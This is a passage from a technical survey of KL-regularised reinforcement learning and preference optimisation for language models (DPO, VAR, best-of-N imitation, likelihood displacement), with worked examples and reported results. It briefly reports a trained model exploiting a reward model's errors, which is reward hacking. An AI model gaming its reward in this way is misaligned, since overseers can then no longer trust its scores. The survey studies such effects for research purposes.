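Structured variational inference removes the problem by restricting the approximating distribution q. Unlike a mean-field q, a structured q keeps some of the dependencies between the hidden variables. Here q covers whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions. Levine sets its probabilities for the first state and for each next state equal to the true ones, leaving only the policy free. In the evidence lower bound, each next state contributes

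log p(s′ | s, a) − log q(s′ | s, a)

which is now zero. With the reference policy as the prior, β times the bound is

E_q[total reward] − β × (expected sum of KL(π(· | s), π_ref(· | s)) over the steps)

This is the standard penalised objective J for a sequence of decisions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting of later steps, penalising the policy at each state is equivalent to penalising the KL over whole trajectories. Maximising the bound step by step from the end gives

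Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

We now take an ordinary average over the world's randomness, while V(s′) remains a soft maximum over what the policy can do next. The table compares the results for the gamble at β = 1.

| Policy | Probability of gambling | Average reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Exact inference | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
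| Dynamics held fixed | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

In the real world, the policy from exact inference does worse than the untrained reference. The restricted approximation gives the best policy, even though it leaves a large gap to the posterior. The log-evidence is 2.22 and the highest possible J is 0.78, so a KL of 1.44 remains. Closing this gap would require making the gamble succeed more often, whereas such a gap is usually an approximation error to reduce.

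The same choice arises when developers infer a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Dai and Du explain that when the environment is random, the original maximum-entropy method uses the optimistic formula, while a later "causal" version uses the ordinary average. The causal version has an advantage in fitting, which needs exact samples from the model, because running its policy in the real environment produces them.

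### Models that use tools or talk to people

A model that calls a tool or talks to a user reads text that it did not write. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive the optimal policy for this case. It follows the repaired rule, which takes a soft maximum over the model's choices and an ordinary average over the tool's outputs. If the tool is a code interpreter whose output depends only on the code, the average has one term and exact inference gives the same policy. The two policies differ when the model reads search results that change or a person's replies.

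*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats the conversation partner as part of the environment. It argues that training on each turn separately is not enough, since a turn may be good because it leads to a better conversation later. Suppose an assistant can either ask what a user means or guess. If one guess in ten delights the user and the rest fail, exact inference will favour guessing, while the repaired rule will favour asking if that reliably leads to a decent answer.

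Developers usually mask tool text, leaving it out of the loss. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) justifies this by arguing that retrieved text does not reflect the model's own reasoning. In the variational derivation, the probabilities of tool outputs also cancel when the dynamics stay fixed, which is another reason to mask them. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also masks tool outputs, so they influence later tokens but add no likelihood terms or gradients. Its objective is average reward minus a KL penalty.

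Published formulas don't always distinguish the policy's tokens from tool responses. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), on training advertising agents, masks tool responses during supervised fine-tuning. But its formula for the reinforcement learning optimum multiplies the reference probability of the whole trajectory by exp(R/β), where R is the trajectory's reward. If tool responses are random, this formula reweights them too, giving a distribution that no policy can produce.

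Masking alone does not prevent the error. Suppose a developer runs the reference policy many times on the gamble, weights each run by exp(r/β) with β = 1, and trains a model to imitate the weighted runs with the outcomes masked. Gambles then make up 85% of the weighted choices, so the model learns the same policy that exact inference gives. Weighting each choice by exp(average reward/β), averaged over repeated runs of the same choice, would bring the share of gambles to the correct 38%.

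Preference data raise a related problem. Xiong and colleagues show that applying DPO to whole trajectories omits a term for luck, which at each step is the value of the state that occurred minus the value expected beforehand. In the gamble, this term is 4.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. If annotators compare one run of the gamble with the sure reward and follow Bradley–Terry, they prefer the gamble 98% of the time when it wins and 27% when it loses, or 34% overall. DPO without the luck term would learn to gamble 34% of the time instead of 38%. Here the bias makes the policy slightly too cautious, unlike the optimism of exact inference.

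This bias does not arise in Xiong and colleagues' experiments because they use code execution for mathematics. Their training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. For random environments, Xiong and colleagues suggest learning a value function first and using it to estimate the missing term, but they leave this to future work.

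## Fitting the policy to the target distribution

Nobody can sample from the target π* directly, so developers move the policy towards it by gradient steps. They must choose how to measure the remaining distance and whose responses to train on. The main options are:

| Method | Objective | Samples needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | minimise KL(π, π*) | the current policy's | good but rarely generated responses disappear |
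| Reward-weighted likelihood | minimise KL(π*, π) | the reference policy's, or a fixed dataset | a few samples carry almost all the weight |
| Best-of-N imitation | minimise KL from the policy to the best-of-N distribution | the policy's, plus the reference's for ranking | poor ranking estimates for the worst responses |
| Expectation–maximisation | raise the likelihood of liked responses and lower that of disliked ones | the reference policy's, with labels | divergence if the tie to the reference is too weak |

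### What each direction of KL does to a limited policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with target probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The policy must choose a response by flipping a coin twice and counting the heads. If heads has probability p, the response probabilities are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p².

Minimising forward KL means maximising the average log-probability of the target's samples, which here is

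log p + log(1 − p) + constant

This is largest at p = 0.5. For reverse KL, setting the derivative to zero gives

log[(1 − p)/p] = (1 − 2p) log 49

The solution p = 0.5 is a local maximum of the divergence, and the two minima are at p ≈ 0.024 and p ≈ 0.976.

| Policy | Response probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| p = 0.024 | 0.953 / 0.047 / 0.001 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

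Minimizing forward KL gives a policy that puts half its probability on the response that the target nearly excludes, because leaving out either good response would make the divergence larger. Minimizing reverse KL gives a policy that keeps one good response and puts almost no probability on the other. If the policy could set all three probabilities freely, minimizing either divergence would make it match the target exactly.

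### Reverse KL by policy gradient

The standard pipeline minimises reverse KL by maximising the penalised objective J. Its gradient is

∇J = E_π[(r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Each update raises the log-probability of responses sampled from the policy whose penalised score is above average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also limits the size of each update, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt. Neither method requires computing the normalising constant Z(x), but both require sampling new responses from the policy throughout training.

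A response that the policy never generates contributes nothing to the estimated gradient. At p = 0.024, the neglected good response appears about once in 1,700 samples, so training is unlikely to recover it.

Training on the policy's own samples can also protect old abilities. Lambert argues that forward KL can cause more forgetting than reverse KL, although it might be expected to cause less because it favours covering the whole target. In his account, imitating the target pulls probability away from what the model had already learned, whereas reverse KL can shift a newly learned behaviour towards the reward and leave older ones alone.

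### Forward KL as weighted imitation

The forward KL splits into an entropy and an average log-probability:

KL(π*, π) = −H(π*) − E_π*[log π(y | x)]

As in supervised fine-tuning, only the second term depends on the policy. To estimate it without samples from π*, multiply and divide by the reference probability:

E_π*[log π(y | x)] = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] log π(y | x)

= E_π_ref[w(x, y) log π(y | x)],  with w(x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

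This is supervised fine-tuning on reference samples, with each sample weighted by w. In the earlier example, the poor, fair and good responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. With β = 0.1, the good response has a weight of about 10 and the others have almost none, so nine samples in ten barely affect training. If the good response had a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, most datasets would not contain it, and weighting cannot add a missing response.

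Generative Distributional Control, which Korbak and colleagues used as an example, minimises forward KL to targets defined by averages. Suppose that 20% of a model's biographies are about women and a developer wants 50%. No single biography can meet this requirement, so it isn't naturally expressed as a reward. The closest distribution to the reference that meets it multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by 4 and renormalises, which gives weights of 2.5 for women and 0.625 for men. The method can sample from an improved policy instead of the reference if it divides by that policy's probabilities when computing the weights. The samples then get closer to the target as training proceeds.

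Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, apply the weights w to a fixed dataset and call the method Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). The difficulty is Z(x), which they estimate from a batch of B prompts with one response each:

Ẑ(x_i) = average over j of exp(r(x_i, y_j)/β) π_ref(y_j | x_i)

Here y_j is the response to prompt j, so most of the responses in the average answer other prompts. If all of them were reference samples for x_i, the correct estimate would be the average of exp(r/β) without the factor π_ref. Du and colleagues justify the factor by assuming that the batch's responses are spread uniformly over all possible texts. But a response written for x_i is usually many orders of magnitude more probable after x_i than a response to another prompt. Its own term then dominates the average, and the weight becomes

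exp(r(x_i, y_i)/β)/Ẑ(x_i) ≈ B/π_ref(y_i | x_i)

The reward cancels, and the formula, taken literally, gives the largest weights to the least probable texts. With text likelihoods around 10⁻⁶⁰, these weights would be enormous. Since training was stable, the code presumably rescales the likelihoods, and the derivation alone does not explain the results.

Du and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on about 8,500 samples and tested them on 8,200 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 25.9 to 45.7 with DPO and to 57.4 with VAR. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 37.7 to 59.5 with DPO and to 62.1 with VAR. The gap was mostly smaller for Llama models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and DPO was slightly ahead on Llama-3.2-3B (69.0 against 68.5). On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO reached 68.2 and VAR 67.3, but an epoch took 2 hours 54 minutes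 with GRPO and 42 minutes with VAR.

The reward model that supplied VAR's weights also graded the outputs, which favours VAR over DPO. GPT-4o is a more independent judge. On the helpfulness prompts, it rated the outputs of an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B above the dataset's preferred responses 78% of the time after VAR and 52% after DPO.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 61.8 on general benchmarks before preference training, 68.4 after VAR and 57.4 after DPO. However, VAR lowered its score on school mathematics from 86.1 to 74.3. In this test, VAR trained only on the best-scored response to each prompt. The test didn't include plain supervised fine-tuning on those responses, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from VAR's weights and how much from good data. Replacing the batch estimate of Z(x) with one from eight reference samples per prompt barely changed the average (68.3). An error in Z(x)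 that depends only on the prompt matters little, because it rescales that prompt's loss without moving its optimum.

### Imitating best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It works well without training the policy, but every answer requires N generations. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) introduces vBoN, which trains a policy to produce the same distribution of responses with one generation per answer.

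Let F(y) be the probability that a reference sample has a lower reward than y. If there are no ties, the procedure returns y when all N samples score at most r(y) but not all of them score below it:

π_bon(y) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))^N − F(y)^N

Best-of-N with N = 4 gives the poor, fair and good responses probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The average reward is 1.21 and the KL from the reference is 0.52. The penalised target with the same average reward has a KL of 0.47, so best-of-N is not optimal for the penalised objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the two distributions become equivalent for long texts if N grows exponentially with length.

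vBoN minimises the reverse KL from the policy to π_bon. Expanding the first power in the formula gives a sum of non-negative terms that includes N F(y)^(N−1) π_ref(y). Keeping only that term and dropping the factor N gives a lower bound:

−KL(π, π_bon) ≥ (N − 1) E_π[log F(y)] − KL(π, π_ref)

Dividing the right-hand side by N − 1 gives the standard objective with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). F depends only on the ranking of the responses. Filtering on annotator agreement can double every reward, but this preserves the ranking and so leaves the objective unchanged.

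The bound is poor for the worst responses. The lowest-ranked response has F = 0 and therefore a reward of minus infinity, although best-of-4 returns it 13% of the time in the example. In practice, developers estimate F from reference samples, and the same problem arises whenever no sample scores lower than y. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* fits a smooth curve to the estimates in its summarisation experiment.

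In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's probability as the reward. They ran each method at several regularisation strengths and checked which trained models were on the Pareto front, where no other model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

| Share of models on the front | vBoN | DPO | PPO | BoNBoN |
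|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against KL | 50% | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| Average reward against KL | 50% | 10% | 33% | 7% |

BoNBoN is another method for imitating best-of-N. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all four methods. Amini and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs, which minimises forward KL to the same distribution, but could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL. Reverse KL therefore did better in a fairly direct comparison of forward and reverse KL.

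In the second experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model not used in training graded the summaries. vBoN with N = 100 clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, where the model favours its most probable tokens, and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-N sampling again performed best.

### Separate terms for liked and disliked responses

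Some feedback consists of a verdict on a single response, such as a thumbs up. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive an objective for such data by expectation–maximisation. Let S be the event that a response is liked, and leave out the prompt to shorten the formulas. The aim is to maximise the log-probability that the policy's response is liked, which the identity behind the evidence lower bound splits in two:

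log Σ_y π(y) p(S | y) = E_q[log(π(y) p(S | y)/q(y))] + KL(q, p_π(y | S))

The response is the hidden variable, and p_π(y | S) is its distribution under the policy given that it is liked. The algorithm alternates two steps:

1. Start from π = π_ref and set q to the exact posterior, q(y) = π_ref(y) p(S | y)/a, where a is the share of reference responses that are liked.
2. Hold q fixed and maximise the bound over the policy. Only E_q[log π(y)] depends on the policy.

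With yes-or-no labels, the second step is supervised fine-tuning on the liked responses, and the disliked ones drop out. To use them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace p(S | y) with one minus the probability of a dislike. With d = 1 − a as the share of disliked responses, this gives

E_q[log π(y)] = (1/a) E_π_ref[log π(y)] − (d/a) E_disliked[log π(y)]

The average over reference samples equals −KL(π_ref, π) plus a constant. Dividing everything by d/a leaves

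−E_disliked[log π(y)] − (1/d) KL(π_ref, π)

The KL term, which anchors the policy to the reference, therefore comes out of the derivation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/d with an adjustable weight, written λ here, and add the liked responses with a mixing weight α:

α E_liked[log π(y)] − (1 − α) E_disliked[log π(y)] − λ KL(π_ref, π)

Without the anchor, this objective has no maximum. The log-probability of a liked response cannot exceed zero, so the gain from raising it is limited. But lowering a disliked response's probability from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ reduces its log-probability by 4.6, lowering it to 10⁻⁶ reduces it by another 4.6, and the objective keeps increasing without limit. The disliked responses also don't determine where the freed probability should go. VAR avoids the problem because its weights are always positive.

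With only disliked responses, the anchor must be strong enough to keep the objective bounded. The coefficient on log π(y) for a disliked response is (λ − 1/d) π_ref(y), so λ must be at least 1/d. If annotators dislike only the poor response in the earlier example and like the other two, d = 0.6 and the threshold is 1.67. At λ = 1, there is no optimum. At the threshold, the optimum is 0/0.75/0.25, the same as for imitating the liked responses. At λ = 2, it is 0.2/0.6/0.2.

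With both kinds of feedback, the threshold is (1 − α)/d. In most of their experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues took four samples and labelled the best two as liked and the worst two as disliked. This makes d = 0.5, so λ must be at least 2 for disliked responses alone and at least 1 for an equal mix. They used 2 for disliked responses alone and 0.5 for the mix. Since 0.5 is below the threshold, something else, such as limited training time, must have kept those runs stable. On simulated control tasks, learning from dislikes alone needed a λ above 1, while learning from likes alone worked at every value from 0 to 2.

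Negative feedback helped most clearly in a robot stacking task. A learned value function labelled the actions in 40,000 recorded episodes as good or bad, and the anchor used all 140,000 available episodes.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Liked actions only | 27 |
| Liked actions and imitation | 26 |
| Disliked actions and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

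Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts with labels from a reward model. Using both kinds of feedback raised the reward faster than using either alone and was competitive with DPO. The model trained on both was also the fastest to exploit the reward model's errors, and its win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, fell partway through training.

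On the control tasks, the reference was regularly replaced with the current policy. If p(S | y) is proportional to exp(r/β), each exact round multiplies the probabilities by this factor, so k rounds give the same target as one round with β/k. Repeated rounds can therefore concentrate a policy even when all settings stay fixed.

### Whether the direction of the KL causes lost diversity

Policies often lose variety during reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether reverse KL causes this. The debate is confusing because "forward" and "reverse" describe both the distance from the policy to the target and the penalty for leaving the reference. Replacing the usual penalty KL(π, π_ref) with KL(π_ref, π) changes the target, which is different from fitting the original target by forward KL.

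*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reverse-KL fit and approximates forward KL within groups of samples. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute it to the reverse-KL penalty. They trained models on mathematics and database queries and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a reverse-KL penalty or none, pass@k often fell below that of the original model, and the trained models solved only about 85% of the problems the original model could solve. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k over GRPO.

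However, Li and colleagues also applied the new penalty only to problems that the original model already solved reliably, used its correct answers as the samples, and left harder problems without any penalty. Rehearsing correct answers, rather than the change in direction, could explain much of the improvement.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that β, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction. The coin-flipping policy failed because it could not represent the target, and a language model is far more flexible. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the target for the forward penalty:

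π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add to one. For the three-response example, the two penalties give these targets:

| Penalty | β | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Forward | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reverse | 0.1 | about 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Forward | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

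At β = 0.1, the forward penalty's target is also concentrated, and the extra probability it leaves elsewhere goes to worse responses. Under both penalties, equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they have under the reference policy. When rewards differ, which response is more probable under the target can depend on β. In one example, a response with reward 1 has about a seventh of the reference probability of a response with reward 0.75. The reverse penalty's target gives more probability to the better response only when β is below 0.132.

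Experiments that vary β suggest that it matters, but that its effect depends on the reference policy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. In a planning task where the initial policy was already diverse, β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83. Rehearsing correct solutions found during training gave 0.56 and 0.80. On a mathematical task, the same β preserved more diversity than rehearsal (0.10 against 0.04), but its pass@8 was much lower (0.21 against 0.82). *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it helps only if the base model is reasonably capable.

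Evidence on which direction of KL penalty works better is mixed. In an ablation on mathematical reasoning, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one, and suggests that the forward penalty kept the output more random than was useful. GX-Chen and colleagues got their best chat results by combining the forward penalty with their reward adjustment. Average scores from a separate reward model were 1.60 for this combination, 1.45 for the adjustment with the reverse penalty and 1.32 for ordinary GRPO. The average numbers of distinct kinds of answer were 4.6, 4.1 and 4.0 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve over GRPO.

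Another of their experiments points to a cause besides the direction and the target. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Because the rewards are equal, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Any run that settled on 2 therefore missed the target, and any run that settled on 1 overshot it unless the original model almost never produced a 2.

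Policy gradient training can overshoot in this way even without sampling noise. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, the fair and good responses both earn a reward of 1 and the poor one 0, and there is no KL penalty. Each score changes in proportion to the response's current probability. The fair response starts three times as probable as the good one, so its score initially rises three times as fast. By the time the poor response has fallen from 60% to 1%, the ratio of fair to good has grown from 3:1 to 24:1. A KL penalty would eventually restore 3:1, but slowly if β is small, and training may stop first.

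In the conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues describe the regulariser's role as "more nuanced", because it determines both the target and the divergence that training minimises. Developers can check which of these explanations applies to a model by comparing the ratio of the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses before and after training. If the ratio is unchanged, any imbalance comes from the target, and correcting it requires changing the rewards or the reference. If the ratio has become more lopsided, the fitting procedure has added to the imbalance, and better optimisation or a different source of samples may help.

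## Writing the preference likelihood directly in terms of the policy

The standard pipeline fits a reward, then trains a policy towards the target distribution that the reward defines. Because that distribution has an explicit formula, one can instead solve the formula for the reward and write the label likelihood in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO this way in 2023.

### From the target to the loss

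Taking logarithms of π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

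Replace π* on the right-hand side with the policy π under training and call the result the margin. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on this margin:

L(π) = −average of log σ(margin)

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. For the poor, fair and good responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the target at β = 1 has implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the actual reward by log Z = 0.77, a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The constants would not cancel between responses to different prompts, so DPO cannot use the cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues recommend.

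*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes out the gradient, which raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x) with the same weight, βσ(−margin). Training starts from the reference policy, where every margin is zero and every pair has weight β/2. The weight then shrinks for pairs ordered correctly, as in reward modelling.

### What the equivalence requires

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimal policies if both optimisations are exact and the reward model and policy can express the same reward functions. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the best of all possible policies.

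The shared optimum is the policy that people's preferences imply only if Bradley–Terry holds with one reward function for everyone. A population with several types of annotator violates this assumption. Both methods then fit the closest Bradley–Terry model, so using a separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

The comparisons must also cover every response whose probability matters. Suppose annotators compare only the poor and good responses. At β = 1, DPO then requires the good response to be 1.23 times as probable as the poor one, but the fair response can have any probability between 0 and 1 without changing the loss. A reward model would at least assign the fair response a reward. If that reward lies between the other two, the fair response has a probability between 18% and 62% under the target. The exact probability still depends on how well the reward model generalises, but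 the KL penalty now applies to the fair response too.

DPO also needs exact response probabilities, which some kinds of language model can only bound.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

Suppose β = 0.1 and both responses have a log-probability of −10 under the reference policy. The margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693. Training then lowers the log-probability of the chosen response to −12 and that of the rejected one to −15. The log-ratios are −2 and −5, so the margin is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. The loss has fallen although the chosen response is only 14% as probable as before. Log-probabilities of −9 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one would give the same loss.

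Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, as happened when their safety training made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests.

Displacement can even be correct. If an annotator chose the fair response over the poor one, the exact target at β = 0.5 lowers the probability of the chosen response from 0.30 to 0.27 and that of the rejected one from 0.60 to 0.07, because probability moves to the good response. Developers therefore need to check which responses gained probability. The risk is higher in mathematics and reasoning, where, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses are correct.

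Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss follows from both the usual penalised objective and one that penalises only the responses in the dataset. Let t be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The penalty is β times the sum of π_ref × t log t, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. If the sum covers all responses, they cannot all shrink to 37% of their reference probabilities, because the probabilities must add to one. If it covers only the two responses in a pair, both can shrink, and the probability they lose can move to other responses without penalty. Whenever some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the seen ones, every optimum of the restricted objective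 gives each seen response at most 37% of its reference probability.

This result describes a solution the loss permits but does not predict which solution training will find. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) also attributes the problem to an oversimplified regulariser. It restores the full regulariser, but has to approximate it because the exact version covers every possible response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised and adds a term to correct this.

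Razin and colleagues explain where the probability goes. A language model scores each next token by multiplying its hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far, by a vector for that token. Suppose the token vectors lie on a single axis of negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. For each unit it moves, the score of "Never" falls by 2 and "No" by 1, while "Yes" rises by 1. Training raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most.

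In "Unintentional Unalignment", Razin et al. derive a similarity score called CHES for longer responses. It sums each response's hidden states, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. On UltraFeedback, a higher score always meant a larger fall in the chosen responses' log-probability (likelihood displacement), and in the lowest-scoring sets the log-probability rose. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted displacement.

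*ECHO* (2026) summarises two other accounts. In one, the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are entangled, so the probabilities of the two responses tend to move together. In the other, lowering the probability of the rejected tokens shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely under the model.

### Repairs for displacement

One fix, DPO-Positive, penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability below its reference value. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts βλ max(0, log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π(y_w | x)]) from the margin, where λ is an adjustable weight. In the example with log-probabilities −12 and −15, the loss is 0.644 at λ = 1, which is below 0.693, so displacement still reduces the loss. At λ = 5 the loss is 1.10, so displacement increases it.

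In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding the chosen response's likelihood to the loss, as a supervised fine-tuning term, prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals by more than adding this term did. In over 70% of the original pairs, both responses were refusals, so most comparisons taught the model little about whether to refuse. However, *ECHO* reports that the fine-tuning term failed to prevent the vocabulary collapse that the paper studies.

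Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. They replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, so lowering a response's probability below its value under the reference model raises the penalty. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, uses log t / t where DPO uses log t. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the original model's.

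| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO barely improved on the original model at any point, so its stability may largely reflect how little it changed the model. The formula supports this reading, since log t / t peaks at t = e and the loss therefore gives no incentive to make a chosen response more than 2.7 times as probable as it was. With β = 0.1, lowering the rejected log-probability from −10 to −13 cuts the SquaredPO loss to 0.002, after which almost no gradient remains. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible.

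### DPO as a weighted projection

Displacement concerns responses that the data say little about. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry with a true reward r*. DPO then chooses the policy whose implicit reward minimises

Σ over pairs of n × KL(true choice probability, implied choice probability)

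where n is the number of times annotators compared the pair. In other words, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express. Gopalan and colleagues call the divergence reverse KL, but it averages over the true probabilities, which makes it a forward KL. Pukdee and colleagues' result for reward models has the same form, but there the misfit came from preferences that no reward could produce. Here a reward does produce them, and the policy cannot express it.

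If the policy class contains the right policy, every KL term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the solution depends on them. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three start at 1/3. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a shared constant. Each pair would be fitted exactly by a different value of βθ:

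| Pair | True difference | Implied difference | Best βθ for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | βθ | 1 |

Only the comparison between responses 1 and 3 pulls θ above zero, where the policy favours response 1 over the better response 2. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the minimising θ is positive when annotators have compared 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. The next table gives the results at β = 1.

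| Training | θ | Probabilities of 1 / 2 / 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 / 0.48 / 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 1 and 3 compared 10 times as often | 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.21 / 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, 1 and 3 compared 100 times as often | 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.10 / 0.26 | 1.85 |
| Two-stage with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 / 0.66 / 0.25 | 2.42 |

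With the unbalanced counts, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses and ends with a lower average reward than the untrained policy, even though nothing is wrong with the labels, the optimiser or the coverage. If the reward model has learned the true rewards, two-stage training with the same one-parameter policy cannot end with a lower average reward than the reference, because staying at the reference incurs no penalty.

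The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has measured how far people's rewards are from those it can express. The general analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, but developers often use values such as 0.01 or 0.1.

### Auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response. The δs may represent only reward changes that would leave the two-stage solution where it is, according to an approximation that is accurate for large β. In the example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must receive the same δ, say a, while response 3 can receive any value. Matching the true rewards then requires

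βθ + a = 2 and −βθ + a = 3

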